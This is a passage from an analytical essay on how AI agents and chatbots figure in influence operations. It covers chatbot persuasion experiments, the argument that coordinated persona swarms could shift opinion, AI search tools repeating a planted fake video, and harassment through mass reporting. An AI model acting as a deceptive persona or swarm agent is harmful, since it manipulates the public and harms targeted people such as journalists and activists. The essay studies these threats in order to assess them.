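The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the single laboratory conversation. Users whose conversations had more natural openings for the subject received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Users whose chatbot argued quietly rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

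A chatbot differs from a fake persona on Facebook, but its quiet arguments resembled social media posts in that they were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, and came up while the user was doing something else. A persona has the further disadvantage that the reader may never have seen it before. But a campaign can show the same reader many accounts and can choose threads where people are already discussing politics. The share of passing readers who change their view is therefore uncertain but probably far below the laboratory rate, and the 1% in the worked example may well be too high.

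An operator could try to engage passing readers by having agents start conversations with them, though the readers would still have to agree to talk. Each conversation used to require a paid person. Agents that posed as people would have to write at human length and speed, so they would lose the advantage that unrestricted AI had in the experiment. But they might still argue as well as a coached champion debater at a tiny fraction of the cost, which would be the operator's main gain.

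### The argument about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues describe how malicious AI swarms could influence people even if no single post or conversation is persuasive. Their argument has four main premises.

1. Agents can keep up lasting personas and embed themselves in a community.
2. Thousands of them can coordinate while appearing to be unconnected.
3. They can adapt by testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that work.
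4. People who see many apparently independent voices agree will take this for the majority view and move towards it.

The first premise has become more plausible since the paper first appeared. Anthropic's newest models do well in the company's simulated campaigns, although agents on Moltbook drifted from their declared personas. Simulations also support the second premise, but close coordination gives investigators more evidence to find.

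The third is weaker. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that swarms can't improve without measurable feedback, and the easiest feedback to collect is engagement. An agent that learns from likes may learn to write funnier posts rather than more persuasive ones.

The fourth argument depends on the size of the community. Forty personas would be a tiny share of the voices in a national debate about immigration, but they would be 40% of the voices in a town's online forum where 60 real people comment regularly. The argument is most convincing for small communities and narrow subjects. It is also largely untested, because the persuasion experiments put each participant in contact with one persuader at a time, not with a group of apparent neighbours.

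Sceptics reply that operators have always been short of attention and trust rather than content. The evidence on exposure supports them on attention. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results make AI look very persuasive, say that limited attention and existing attitudes have held back lasting changes in opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either constraint. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, the online-influence researcher Renée DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

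Schroeder and colleagues concede that field experiments have found at most modest attitude shifts, but argue that language models remove the limits that human labour placed on earlier campaigns. They also expect persistence to help, because agents that stay in a community for a long time could gradually shift its discussions.

This answer deals with trust better than with attention. A persona that spends six months recommending plumbers in a small town forum may well earn some trust, and the forum's members already read each other's posts. But the agents in a national campaign have to compete for readers with everyone else who uses the same tools. Familiarity may also not be enough to change opinions. In the study by Velez and colleagues, users came to trust their chatbot slightly more during the first month, but its quiet arguments still had little effect.

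Campaigns may be able to get around the attention problem by reaching people through search engines and AI tools. The French agency's articles were meant for search engines as well as people, to raise its sites' rankings. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fake video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, that appeared the day after early voting began in Texas in October 2026. Investigators have linked the video to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it.

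An article with 20 human readers could reach far more people in this way, through a source they trust more than an unknown website. The number it reaches depends on what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September, a small share of a very large total.

### Harms that need no mass persuasion

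Some operations try to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their study of 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had invented. Each story had a distinctive keyword, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had previously used alongside Zelenskyy's name. In the week after it appeared, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all discussion of him on X.

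The 8% shows that the campaign took up a sizeable part of the conversation, but not that anyone believed its stories, because a keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk them. Even so, Linvill points out that politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they think. Storm-1516 drew this attention with 11 stories, while the French agency's 8,913 articles drew little response. The Russian campaign placed its stories with influencers who already had audiences.

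Harassment needs even less reach. If forty personas each write ten messages a day, those 400 messages would go unnoticed in a national debate but could overwhelm one journalist. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the target may have left public life before anyone discovers that the outrage was fake. The operation that tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria also planned to attack Uyghur journalists abroad, partly by having many accounts report them to platforms at once. Mass reporting needs no readers, since its aim is to get the target's account suspended. Anthropic describes this plan but doesn't say whether the operators carried it out.

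Laboratory results should carry over best to targeted deception, because the target is already taking part in a conversation. The Iranian exile operation rated only Category Two, yet its operators spoke to a real activist's contacts in his name and analyzed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. A person who confides in a false friend can be harmed even if nobody else sees the exchange. The UAE-directed operation's testimony for the United Nations was meant for a few officials, so measuring public spread would miss most of its possible effect.

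Finally, fake accounts can make people distrust real ones. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes how generative AI is creating a crisis of authenticity and trust that hostile actors then exploit. Even without prompting from a propagandist, participants in the experiment by Yan and colleagues took 28% of their human teammates for AI. Neighbours may dismiss a resident with a sincere complaint about a bridge as a bot, and a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

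It is very hard to measure how much any one campaign adds to this distrust. The distrust also creates a problem for defenders, because when they expose a network, the public learns that some of the people they talk to online are not real. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure for that reason.
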